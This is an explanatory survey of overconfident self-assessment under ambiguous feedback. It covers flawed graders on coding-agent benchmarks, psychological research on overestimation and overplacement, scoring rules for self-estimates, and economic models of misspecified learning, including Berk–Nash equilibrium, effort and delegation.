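# Overconfident self-assessment in AI systems under ambiguous feedback

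## Overconfidence, ambiguous feedback and how self-assessments are scored

An agent is overconfident when it overestimates its ability or its chance of success at a task. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system, such as a language model that writes software. An overconfident agent does worse than it expects, and how it explains the shortfall affects what it does next. Clear feedback would show the agent its mistake. When feedback is ambiguous, several causes could explain the outcome, so the agent can blame a hard task, a weak colleague or an unfair grader. Economists have modelled what happens to people who draw such conclusions and act on them. Language models that work as agents also receive ambiguous feedback, often from flawed automatic graders.

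SWE-Bench Pro is a software engineering benchmark with 731 public tasks. In each, a coding agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code) receives a written instruction and must produce a patch, a set of changes to an existing program, which hidden tests then grade. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of the benchmark, describes a task involving vuls, an open-source vulnerability scanner. The instruction was to fall back on the name of an application's directory, and two agent setups did so and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test accepted only "Sample", because the reference solution removed the ".app" suffix, which the instruction didn't mention.

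An agent that learns only that its patch failed cannot tell why. Its code may be wrong, or it may have misread a clear instruction. The tests may require behaviour that the instruction left out, as in the vuls task. The failure may also have nothing to do with the patch. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks in which any unrelated or unreliable test in the same file could make a correct solution fail. The sensible response depends on the cause, since faulty code needs fixing but an unreliable test calls for a second run.

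Agents are often right to suspect the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. For an older benchmark, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and reported material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description didn't mention, so many valid solutions crashed. This sample overrepresents faulty tests, because models are more likely to fail problems whose tests are faulty. Dan and colleagues observe that as agents improve, a growing share of their remaining failures comes from the tasks, so a better agent has more reason to suspect the tests when it fails.

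Passing tests is also ambiguous feedback. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found that one in five "solved" patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified were wrong and had passed only because the tests were weak. Stricter tests can introduce other errors. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such evidence, Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of 500 tasks because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution. Agents also write their own tests while they work, and these need checking too. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) warns that a test suite that rejects incorrect patches is still unreliable if it also rejects correct ones.

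### Three meanings of overconfidence

Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them with examples from a quiz:

- Overestimation is too high a view of one's own performance, ability or chance of success. A student who believes that she answered five of ten questions correctly, and answered three, has overestimated her score.
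- Overplacement is too high a view of one's rank. A student who thinks that she came top, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
- Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

People can overestimate their own scores while ranking themselves too low against others, and the reverse. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On hard quizzes, participants scored 0.71 on average and afterwards estimated 1.50. On easy quizzes, they scored 8.86 and estimated 8.64, a slight underestimate. Yet they ranked themselves too low against others on the hard quizzes and too high on the easy ones.

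Moore and Healy explain the pattern by imperfect information. A person who finishes a quiz has a prior expectation *m* and a rough impression *y* of how it went. Her best estimate lies between them, at *wm* + (1 − *w*)*y*, where the weight *w* is larger when the impression is less reliable. If she expected 5 and the quiz was unexpectedly hard, her estimate stays above her true score on average. She knows even less about other people's scores, so her estimates of those stay even closer to 5, and she concludes that others beat her. This explanation does not involve vanity, and it applies to any agent facing tasks that someone else selected for their difficulty. Some overestimation on such tasks is compatible with sensible use of limited information.

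Moore and Healy also criticise the most common measure of overconfidence, which asks people how sure they are of each answer. On a question with two options, being too sure that one's answer is right counts as both overestimation and overprecision. On coding tasks, an agent can also be too sure that its patch will fail, which combines overprecision with underestimation. Asking how many tasks in a batch the agent expects to solve gives a cleaner measure of overestimation.

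Overconfidence is also probably not a fixed trait. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) found that individuals' overconfidence was somewhat stable across domains and over time, but that different measures of overprecision agreed little with one another. They found more consistent evidence that overconfidence varies with the situation. Overconfidence measured on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to overconfidence on another.

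In the theory of misguided learning, a wrong belief about oneself produces wrong beliefs about one's surroundings. The theory concerns overestimation. From here on, "overconfidence" means overestimation unless otherwise specified.

### When apparent overconfidence is rational

Much of the popular evidence for overconfidence comes from how people rank themselves against others. Most drivers, for instance, rate themselves above the median. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* that such data alone cannot show overconfidence, because people who reason perfectly from their own experience can give the same ratings.

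Their earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), describes a population with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skilled drivers, whose chances of an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. At first, no driver knows his own skill level. After one period, 60% of the drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them should believe he is high-skilled with probability 5/9, medium with probability 1/3 and low with probability 1/9, so 60% of the population correctly judge that they are probably in the top third. The 40% who had an accident should put the probabilities at 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Averaged over everyone, the beliefs match the true proportions, and nobody has made an error. Benoît and Dubra argue that a survey of rankings cannot establish that people are overconfident, though they do not claim that people are free of overconfidence.

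*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) carried out better tests that the argument suggested. If a share *x* of people each believe they have at least a *q* chance of being in the top *y* of the population, then *qx* cannot exceed *y* in a rational population, because there would not be enough places at the top. A stricter test checks whether at least a fraction *q* of those people actually finish there. If everyone states their probability of finishing in the top half, the average must be 50%.

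In their first experiment, 129 people chose between a bet on their own score in an easy quiz and a lottery with known odds. About 74% preferred to bet on reaching the top half over a 50% lottery, which passes the first test even though it looks overconfident. About 52% preferred to bet on reaching the top 30%, which is also within the limit of 60%. At least half of that group should have reached the top 30%, but only 32.8% did. Fewer than 1% of samples from a rational population would fall so far short. In the second experiment, 74 students estimated their chance of finishing in the top half at 67.2% on average.

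These results are evidence of real overplacement, with some doubt about its size. People may enjoy betting on themselves, and in the second experiment, overstating one's chances by 30 points cost less than 54 cents on average. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, measured this preference for betting on oneself. They found that with a widely used type of elicitation method, which the second experiment also used, people reported beliefs 18% higher than the ones they held. Correcting 67.2% by the same proportion gives about 57%, still above 50%. Cheung and Johnstone (2017), in *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, inferred beliefs from investment choices instead and found aggregate overconfidence only among participants who had received minimal feedback on a trial task, which suggests that good feedback can remove much of it.

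Researchers can avoid the ranking problem with AI systems by comparing a model's stated chance of success directly with its results. The model's estimates should still match its results on average, but only across the whole range of tasks for which it formed them. If its results fall below its estimates on a set of unusually hard tasks, that is weaker evidence of overconfidence.

### Noisy, conflicting and confounded feedback

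Feedback can be unclear in several ways, and the remedies differ. Noisy feedback contains random error, as when a test sometimes fails for no reason. Running the test repeatedly shows how often a patch passes, because the errors average out.

Conflicting feedback comes from graders who disagree. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. The engineers' judgments overlapped in 74% of cases on the kinds of fault the agents had identified. When graders disagree, the agent being graded can at least tell that some grader is wrong, and more graders may resolve the disagreement if they do not share the same blind spots. Mixed feedback includes conflicting signals as well as runs of results with both successes and failures.

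Feedback is confounded when an agent sees only the joint effect of its ability and its surroundings. *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020) describes a student who sees only her total mark. A mark of 3 could mean six correct answers from a marker who credits half of them, or four from a marker who credits three-quarters. If she works the same way each time, after a hundred more marks she will know her average very precisely but still be unable to separate her ability from the marker's harshness.

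The theory of misguided learning concerns this kind of feedback. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) presents a model in which output depends on the agent's action, its ability, an external factor and random noise. The external factor, which economists call the fundamental, is an unknown feature of the surroundings that affects both the output and the best action. The noise averages out over time, but a false belief about ability distorts what the agent infers about the external factor.

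Suppose that 10% of coding tasks have tests that reject every patch, and that an agent solves half of the remaining tasks. Out of 100 tasks it fails 55, and faulty tests cause 10 of those failures. If the agent is certain that it solves 90% of tasks with sound tests, it can explain the 55 failures only by concluding that half of all tasks, rather than 10%, have faulty tests. It would then attribute 50 failures to the tests and 5 to itself. More results like these would make it surer of this conclusion. The agent could discover its error only by doubting its ability or by finding other evidence, such as the tests themselves.

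### Scoring self-estimates

A self-estimate is a model's stated probability that it will succeed at a given task. Researchers score self-estimates in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a model might attempt five tasks with self-estimates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and succeed on only the first and third, so the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0.

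The overconfidence gap is the average self-estimate minus the actual success rate. Here the average estimate is 80% and the success rate is 40%, so the gap is 40 percentage points. A negative gap indicates underconfidence. The gap can be zero even when individual estimates have large errors, if those errors cancel out.

The Brier score looks at each task separately. It is the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, so lower is better:

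(0.01 + 0.81 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.49) / 5 = 0.368

The score rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of success is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Moore and Healy paid their participants by a related quadratic rule to encourage honest estimates.

Calibration error measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The calculation groups tasks with similar estimates, takes the absolute difference between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. The two tasks at 0.9 had a success rate of 0.5, the one at 0.8 had a rate of 1, and the two at 0.7 had a rate of 0. The differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, so the calibration error is 0.48. The result depends on the grouping. With all five tasks in a single group, it would be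 0.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well the estimates separate tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For example, suppose two successes have estimates of 0.9 and 0.8, and three failures have one estimate of 0.9 and two below 0.8. This gives six pairs of a success and a failure. The success at 0.9 ties with one failure and is higher than the other two, which adds 2.5. The success at 0.8 is higher than two failures, which adds 2. The AUROC is therefore 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

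Subtracting 0.4 from every estimate removes the gap. The table compares the adjusted estimates with the original ones and with those of a model that outputs 0.4 for every task.

| Measure | Original estimates | Each lowered by 0.4 | 0.4 for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 40 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.368 | 0.208 | 0.240 |
| Calibration error | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0 |
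| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The Brier score falls by 0.16, the square of the gap (0.4²). The remaining 0.208 comes from errors that vary from task to task, which a uniform correction cannot remove. AUROC stays the same because the estimates keep the same order. The model that always states 0.4 has perfect calibration on these tasks but no discrimination, so its estimates are useless for choosing which tasks to attempt.

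Five tasks are too few for firm conclusions. Even if the original estimates had been exactly right and the tasks independent, the model would have solved two or fewer about one time in twenty. The scores also depend on the grader's verdicts being correct. If a faulty test had rejected a correct patch for the second task, correcting that verdict would reduce the original estimates' gap from 40 points to 20 and raise their AUROC from 0.75 to 1.

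## How overconfidence about oneself produces false beliefs about the world

In the model by Heidhues and colleagues, an agent repeats one task and learns only about its surroundings. In each period its output is

*q* = *Q*(*e*, *a*, φ) + noise,

where *e* is the action it chooses, *a* is its ability and φ is the external factor. Its true ability is *A* and the true external factor is Φ, and neither changes over time. The agent is certain that its ability is *ã*, which is higher than *A*. No result shakes this belief, which stands in for whatever keeps people's opinions of themselves high.

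The agent's reasoning is otherwise sound. It starts with a correct prior distribution for φ, updates it by Bayes' rule after each output, and takes the action that looks best for the current period. But its model is misspecified, because it considers every possible value of the external factor and only one, incorrect value of ability.

Output rises with ability and with the external factor. In any given circumstances one action is best, and that action rises with the external factor. These directions are conventions, since one could reverse the sign of any variable. The substantive assumption is that the best action does not also rise with ability. Some kinds of teamwork violate this assumption, and overconfidence may then do no harm in the long run.

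### An agent that tries to match its surroundings

In the simplest version of the model, output is

*q* = *a* + φ − *L*(*e* − φ) + noise.

The loss *L* is zero when the action equals the external factor, and it grows with the distance between them. The best action is therefore *e* = φ, whatever the agent's ability. The agent observes its output but not the loss, so it cannot tell a poor external factor from a poorly chosen action.

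Heidhues and colleagues illustrate this version with drug policy. A policymaker chooses how liberal the drug laws should be, and the best choice depends on underlying conditions in the population. An overconfident policymaker will find drug-related crime worse than predicted, conclude that conditions are worse than they seemed, and tighten the laws. If the old laws suited the true conditions, the new ones will do worse, which the policymaker will take as further evidence of bad conditions. In another example, a person who overrates their own attractiveness decides that their partner is less kind than they had thought and becomes more aggressive, which makes the partner less kind. These examples are illustrations, not tests, and Heidhues and colleagues say they know of no compelling direct evidence that politicians are overconfident.

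Suppose, for example, that *A* = Φ = 0 and *ã* = 1, so the agent overrates its ability by 1. Let the loss be *L*(*x*) = *k*|*x*|, where *k* is the output lost for each unit of mismatch between the action and the external factor. Heidhues and colleagues assume a smooth loss, whereas this one has a kink at zero, but it simplifies the arithmetic without changing the argument. The best action is 0, which produces an average output of 0.

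Suppose first that *k* = 0.5 and that the agent must always take action 0. It begins with the correct belief that φ is 0 and expects an output of 1, but output averages 0. The only value of φ that would explain this is −0.67, which solves 1 + φ − 0.5|φ| = 0. The agent therefore attributes 0.67 of the shortfall to poor surroundings and the other 0.33 to its action, which would be slightly wrong if the surroundings were that poor. This misguided learning does not lower output, because the agent's action stays the same.

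Now the agent chooses its action. To make the steps visible, we assume that it keeps each action until its belief settles, then switches to the action that looks best. At a belief of −0.67, it moves to action −0.67, expecting to remove the mismatch and raise output from 0 to 0.33. In fact the move creates a mismatch, and average output falls to −0.33. Only φ = −1.11 can explain that figure, so the agent lowers its action again.

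| Stage | Action | Output expected | Average output | New belief about φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| 3 | −1.11 | −0.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1.41 | −0.41 | −0.70 | −1.60 |
| Limit | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

As the belief approaches −2, the agent's forecasts get more accurate while its performance gets worse. At the first stage it overestimated its output by 1. In the limit it predicts its output exactly, but loses 1 per period compared with the best action.

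### Surprise and stable beliefs

Heidhues and colleagues find the end point of this process with a surprise function. If the agent believes that the external factor is φ, it takes the action that looks best at that belief, written *e*(φ). The surprise is the average output it gets minus the average output it expects:

Γ(φ) = *Q*(*e*(φ), *A*, Φ) − *Q*(*e*(φ), *ã*, φ).

A belief is stable when the average surprise is zero. The agent then produces, on average, what it expects, so its results give it no reason to change that belief. At any other belief, the average surprise is positive or negative, and evidence builds up that φ is higher or lower than the agent believes.

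In the example, the agent gets −*k*|φ| and expects 1 + φ. With *k* = 0.5, the surprise is −1 at a belief of 0, −0.5 at −1, zero at −2 and +0.5 at −3. An agent with a belief above −2 does worse than it expects and becomes more pessimistic, while an agent with a belief below −2 does better than it expects and becomes less pessimistic, so both end at −2.

An output function could have several stable beliefs. Heidhues and colleagues show that the matching version has exactly one if the loss always rises by less than one unit per unit of mismatch. More general output functions also have exactly one if the overconfidence is small enough, the effect of ability is bounded and the effect of the external factor never shrinks towards zero.

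They also limit how far the belief can fall below the truth. The limit is the overconfidence, *ã* − *A*, multiplied by the ratio of the largest effect a unit of ability can have on output to the smallest effect a unit of the external factor can have. In the example, a unit of ability always adds 1, and a unit of φ adds at least 1 − *k*, because a higher φ can also increase the mismatch. The ratio is therefore 1/(1 − *k*), or 2 when *k* is 0.5. The agent's error equals the limit.

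### Why freedom to adjust makes beliefs worse

The agent that had to stay at action 0 ended with a belief of −0.67, and the agent that could adjust its action ended at −2. Heidhues and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An agent that must keep one action, at or above the best one, settles on a belief below the truth, and an agent that can adjust its action as it learns settles on an even lower belief. The same holds if the fixed action is slightly below the best one. Being able to adjust also reduces long-run output, as long as the starting action was not too far from the best.

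The agent misjudges how changing its action will affect output. It overestimates its ability and underestimates the external factor, and both errors can make a higher action seem less worthwhile than it is. In the example, only the second error matters, because ability doesn't affect the best action. When the agent lowers its action, output falls by more than it predicted, or falls when it predicted a rise. Because the agent believes the change was an improvement, it blames the external factor for the shortfall. In self-defeating learning, the agent therefore responds to each false conclusion in a way that produces evidence for the next.

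The theory differs from a simpler account in which people just blame others for failure. Under the theory, an agent that blames its surroundings but doesn't act on that belief is wrong about them only to a limited degree, and the large errors come from acting on the belief.

### Why costlier mistakes push beliefs further from the truth

In this model, the agent learns less accurately when mistakes cause larger losses. At *k* = 0.9, its belief falls to −10 and it loses 9 per period, nine times the amount by which it overrates its ability.

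If the agent believed the true value of φ, it would expect 1 more unit of output than it gets, and its belief settles only when that gap has closed. Each unit of pessimism lowers the output it expects by 1. But the agent also acts on its pessimism, which lowers its actual output by *k*. Each unit therefore closes the gap by only 1 − *k*, so the agent needs 1/(1 − *k*) units to close it. That is two units when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. At *k* = 1 the gap would never close and the belief would fall without limit, so the model requires *k* to be less than 1.

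Heidhues and colleagues prove a general result about two tasks that have the same best action and the same best achievable output in all circumstances, and differ only in how much a wrong action reduces output. The agent's belief settles further below the truth on the task where a wrong action reduces output more. They describe this as a surprising and potentially testable prediction.

This prediction is about the long run, and a short experiment could find the opposite. In the staged version, the first three beliefs are −0.53, −1.02 and −1.50 with *k* = 0.9, against −0.67, −1.11 and −1.41 with *k* = 0.5. The task with *k* = 0.9 therefore produces the smaller error until the third stage. This is because an agent that thinks its action is badly mismatched can attribute more of the shortfall to the mismatch, and so needs less pessimism about φ. Beliefs also approach their limit more slowly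 with *k* = 0.9. After ten stages the agent with *k* = 0.5 has almost reached its limit of −2, while the agent with *k* = 0.9 is at about −4.2, less than halfway to its limit of −10.

### Underconfidence corrects itself

The model also covers an agent that underestimates its ability. Let *ã* = −1, with everything else as before. At the true value of φ, this agent expects −1 and gets 0, so it concludes that its surroundings are better than it thought. It raises its action, which creates a mismatch and lowers its output. The lower output is evidence against the optimistic belief that caused the change, which limits the error.

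Each unit of optimism raises expected output by 1 and lowers actual output by *k*, so the gap between them now closes by 1 + *k*. With *k* = 0.5, the belief settles at 0.67 and the loss is 0.33. The table also includes the case in which the agent must stay at action 0.

| | Belief if action stays at 0 | Belief if free to adjust | Loss if free to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident by 1, *k* = 0.5 | −0.67 | −2 | 1 |
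| Overconfident by 1, *k* = 0.9 | −0.53 | −10 | 9 |
| Underconfident by 1, *k* = 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Underconfident by 1, *k* = 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Being able to adjust its actions makes an overconfident agent's belief about its surroundings less accurate, but makes an underconfident agent's belief more accurate. An underconfident agent that never changes its action could keep believing that its surroundings are excellent and that it is failing to exploit them. Once it tries to exploit them, the poor results show that its surroundings are not as good as it believed.

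Heidhues and colleagues prove that, for any loss function the model allows, an underconfident agent's error about its surroundings and its loss per period are both smaller than its underconfidence. An agent that underrates its ability by 1 also overrates its surroundings, which raises the output it expects. If it lost 1 or more, its output would be lower than it expected, and its belief would not be stable. An overconfident agent's loss, by contrast, can be any multiple of its original error. The proof covers only the matching version of the model and only the harm from false beliefs about the surroundings. An underconfident agent could lose much more in other ways, for example by never attempting a task at which it would succeed.

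### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general account of where learning can end when an agent's model leaves out the truth. Their definition covers one agent or several, and any misspecified model that meets some technical conditions. For a single agent, a way of acting is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- The agent's actions are the best ones given the belief.
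- The belief gives weight only to the explanations that best fit the results those actions produce.

Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs in place of the second.

Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given action, this is the average of ln(*p*/*p′*), where *p* is the true probability of the outcome that occurs and *p′* is its probability under the proposed explanation. The total weights each action's divergence by how often the agent takes that action. It is zero only if the explanation gives the right probabilities for every action the agent takes. Actions the agent never takes have no weight, so the agent can hold false beliefs about them indefinitely.

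This measure is the right one for an agent that follows Bayes' rule, because the odds on the worse-fitting of two explanations shrink exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences. For the overconfident agent at action 0, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between the true and predicted averages. The true value φ = 0 predicts an average of 1 when the real average is 0, so its divergence is 0.5, while the false value −0.67 has a divergence of zero. After 20 observations, the odds on the true value relative to the false one have typically fallen by a factor of about 22,000.

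In the overconfidence model, a stable belief and the action that looks best given that belief form a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Heidhues and colleagues show that every equilibrium in which the agent settles on a single action has this form.

The general definition also covers errors that have nothing to do with overconfidence. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the next one. The two performances are independent, and the instructor has no influence on either. Even so, performance tends to fall after a very good result and rise after a very bad one. An instructor who does not allow for this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and begins to criticise some above-average work. The performances that still receive praise are then more exceptional, so the drop after praise is larger and the false belief seems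 better supported. If undeserved criticism carries almost no penalty for the instructor, the instructor eventually stops giving praise altogether.

A false model does not always lead to a bad action. In another example, two workers misunderstand a progressive income tax. One believes that an extra pound is taxed at their average rate, and so works too much. The other wrongly believes that extra income is taxed at the same rate at every income level, but learns the correct rate for the income they actually earn and works the right amount. The harm depends on whether the error distorts the agent's estimate of what changing its action would do.

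*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) studies agents whose actions change the circumstances they face later. It gives conditions under which long-run beliefs and behaviour move in a predictable direction when the task changes, and an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by using a misspecified model. Ghosh shows that these results can apply to a dynamic version of the overconfident agent.

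### Why beliefs settle

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but this does not establish whether it settles at all. Earlier theorems in statistics mostly concern observers who don't influence the data they receive, whereas an overconfident agent's belief determines its action, and its action determines how misleading the next result will be.

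Heidhues and colleagues proved that the belief in their model approaches the stable belief with probability 1, and that the action approaches the one that looks best there. Their proof follows what the agent eventually rules out:

1. Over a long period, random noise averages out, so the agent's belief changes by about as much as one would expect from its average surprises.
2. If results keep coming in above what some value of φ predicts, the agent eventually rules out that value in favour of higher ones. If they keep coming in below, it rules out that value in favour of lower ones.
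3. An agent with a correct view of its ability would therefore learn the truth. Whatever it did, its results would be better than any φ below Φ predicts and worse than any φ above Φ predicts.
4. An overconfident agent's results are worse than they would be if it had the ability it claims. It must therefore end up with beliefs at or below the truth, though no lower than the limit described earlier. This leaves a range of values that it might go on believing.
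5. A range of possible beliefs implies a range of possible actions, because the best action rises with φ.
6. If the bottom of the range were below the stable belief, every action the agent might still take would give better results than that bottom value predicts. The agent would then rule it out, which contradicts its being the bottom of the range. The same argument applies in reverse at the top, so the range must shrink to the stable belief.

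In the example with *k* = 0.5, the lower limit is already −2, so only the upper limit has to fall. Actions no higher than 0 rule out beliefs above −0.67. The agent's actions must then eventually fall to about −0.67 or below, which rules out beliefs above −1.11, and the next round rules out those above −1.41. These limits match those in the staged version, even though the agent now changes its action every period.

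The theorem needs several assumptions besides those of the basic model. There must be only one stable belief, and the effects of the action and of ability on output must be bounded. The effect of the external factor must stay between two positive limits, so that the agent always learns something from a result but never too much, and there is also a limit on how quickly this effect can change. The proof does not establish how long the process takes, which matters for observing it in a finite experiment.

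The agent in this theorem also ignores the future. A patient agent might choose a worse action now to learn more. Heidhues and colleagues extended the result to patient agents when output is linear in φ, under some further technical conditions. Every action then gives a usable signal about φ, so the agent becomes certain in the long run whatever it does. Experimenting loses its value, and the agent ends up behaving like one that ignores the future. This extension does not cover the matching version, which is not linear in φ.

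*Convergence in models of misspecified learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2021) proves a broader theorem by assuming that noise affects the external factor, as when a colleague has good and bad days, rather than being added to the output. The agent can then convert each output into a single estimate of that day's conditions. If the noise is normally distributed, the agent's belief depends only on the average and number of these estimates. Each new estimate moves the average less than the last, so over a long period the belief follows nearly the same path as it would without noise, and it converges.

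The 2021 theorem allows several stable beliefs, but the agent can end up at only some of them. The agent's belief moves towards a stable belief if surprises are positive just below it and negative just above it. If the signs are reversed, any small deviation grows. In one of the paper's examples, consumers try to match their spending to the state of the economy and do not realise that their own spending affects it. The true state is 0, which is a stable belief because it produces no surprise on average. But a slightly optimistic belief raises spending, which improves the economy by more than the belief predicted and makes consumers more optimistic. They always end up either too optimistic or too pessimistic, with equal probability.

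### Models in which beliefs never settle

Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991) describes a seller whose beliefs cycle. Esponda and Pouzo give a numerical example of the same type. A monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. Average demand is 42 − 4 × price, so the monopolist sells 34 units and earns 68 at the low price, and sells 2 units and earns 20 at the high price. The monopolist knows that demand is a straight line, *a* − *b* × price, but wrongly believes that *a* lies between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5.

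If the monopolist keeps charging 2, the line that fits its sales is *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. On that line, it would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and earn 100, so it raises its price to 10. But it then sells only 2 units. Every line it considers possible that fits this result implies earnings of more than 50 at a price of 2, so it wants to switch back. Neither price alone is therefore an equilibrium. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. It then believes the two prices are equally profitable, and it predicts the wrong sales at both.

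The seller cycles because it can only jump between two distant prices, and each price produces evidence in favour of the other. In the 2021 paper, a firm can charge any price. Its true demand is 6 − 3 × price over the relevant range, but the firm believes that demand falls by only 1 for each unit of price, and it tries to learn the starting level. It settles at a price of 1.5, where it sells exactly what it expects, although the best price is 1. If the same firm could charge only 1 or 2, it would never settle. From sales at a price of 1, it would infer a starting level of 4, which makes 2 look better. From sales at 2, it would infer a starting level of 2, which makes 1 look better. Proofs of convergence for overconfident agents likewise rely on small changes in belief leading to small changes in action.

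Patience can also prevent beliefs from settling. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, gave a seller three prices, rescaled to −1, 0 and 1, and two theories of demand, both false. The theories predict these profits:

| Price | First theory | Second theory | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

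A seller who is confident in the first theory charges 1, but the results there fit the second theory better. A seller who is confident in the second charges −1, where the results fit the first better. Either way, the seller becomes less certain. The middle price looks best to an unsure seller, but it provides no evidence for either theory because both predict the same profit there. An impatient seller ends up at the middle price and stays, which happens to be the best choice. A sufficiently patient seller never chooses it, because experimenting with one of the other prices always seems worth the cost. This seller experiments forever and earns 1 less per period.

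A patient agent with a misspecified model can keep expecting to learn something useful however much data it has, whereas with a correct model it would eventually learn enough to stop experimenting. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) showed in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that some Berk–Nash equilibria cannot be long-run outcomes. An equilibrium action can be a long-run outcome only if it is the best choice under every explanation that fits its results equally well, rather than just one.

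## Effort, delegation and quitting under a false view of one's ability

Heidhues and colleagues apply their model to three decisions facing an agent that infers what its surroundings are like from disappointing results: how hard to work, how much to delegate and whether to quit. In the matching version of the model, the best action does not depend on the agent's ability. For these decisions it sometimes does, and overconfidence can then be harmless or even useful.

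### How hard to work

An employee or student often does not know how well effort pays. Heidhues and colleagues describe this situation with the output function

*Q* = (*a* + *e*)φ − *c*(*e*),

where *e* is effort, *c*(*e*) is its cost and φ is the rate at which the surroundings reward both talent and effort. The agent sees its grades, promotions or other rewards, but does not see φ.

Suppose the cost of effort is *e*²/2 and *A* = Φ = 1. One more unit of effort adds φ to output and *e* to the cost, so the best effort is φ. An agent with an accurate view of itself chooses effort 1 and produces 1.5 on average. An overconfident agent with *ã* = 2 that starts with the correct belief about φ also chooses effort 1, but it expects to produce 2.5.

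If this agent had to keep its effort at 1, it would explain the shortfall by settling on the φ that solves (2 + 1)φ − 0.5 = 1.5, which is 0.667. An agent that can adjust its effort cuts it to 0.667, expecting output to rise from 1.5 to 1.556. Output instead falls to 1.444, and the agent becomes more pessimistic. As before, the table assumes that the agent keeps each level of effort until its belief settles.

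| Stage | Effort | Output expected | Average output | New belief about φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.556 | 1.444 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.445 | 1.430 | 0.619 |
| Limit | 0.618 | 1.427 | 1.427 | 0.618 |

The stable belief φ satisfies φ² + φ = 1. The agent ends up working 38% less than it should because it thinks effort achieves little.

The loss of output is 0.073, or about 5%, whereas the same overconfidence caused losses of 1 or 9 units in the matching examples. Small errors in effort reduce output only slightly here, and effort cannot fall below zero, so even an extremely overconfident agent loses at most 0.5. An agent loses more by underrating its ability by 0.5 (0.039) than by overrating it by the same amount (0.024).

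There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may help explain why many people underestimate the returns to a college education, but say its role needs more research. In the experiment by Marray and colleagues, overconfident participants did reduce their effort as they learned. Observers can also misjudge the return to effort. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) models a society that watches an agent's results and settles on a wrong estimate of how productive the agent's effort is.

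### How much to delegate

In the delegation model, a team member of ability *a* hands over a share *e* of the work to a teammate of unknown ability φ. Team output is

*Q* = *a u*(*e*) + φ *v*(*e*),

where, as the team member delegates more, *u* falls at an increasing rate and *v* rises at a diminishing rate. Someone who is more able should delegate less, and someone with a more able teammate should delegate more.

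For example, let *u*(*e*) = 1 − *e*² and *v*(*e*) = 1 − (1 − *e*)². The best share to delegate is φ/(*a* + φ), the teammate's share of the team's total ability. If both people have ability 1, each should do half the work, and the team produces 1.5. Suppose one of them decides the split and believes their own ability is 1.2. Starting with a correct view of the teammate's ability, they delegate 45% and expect an output of 1.65. The team produces 1.50, so they conclude that the teammate is weaker than they thought and take back some of the work, which lowers output further. Their estimate of the teammate's ability settles at 0.72, where they delegate 37% and the team produces 1.47.

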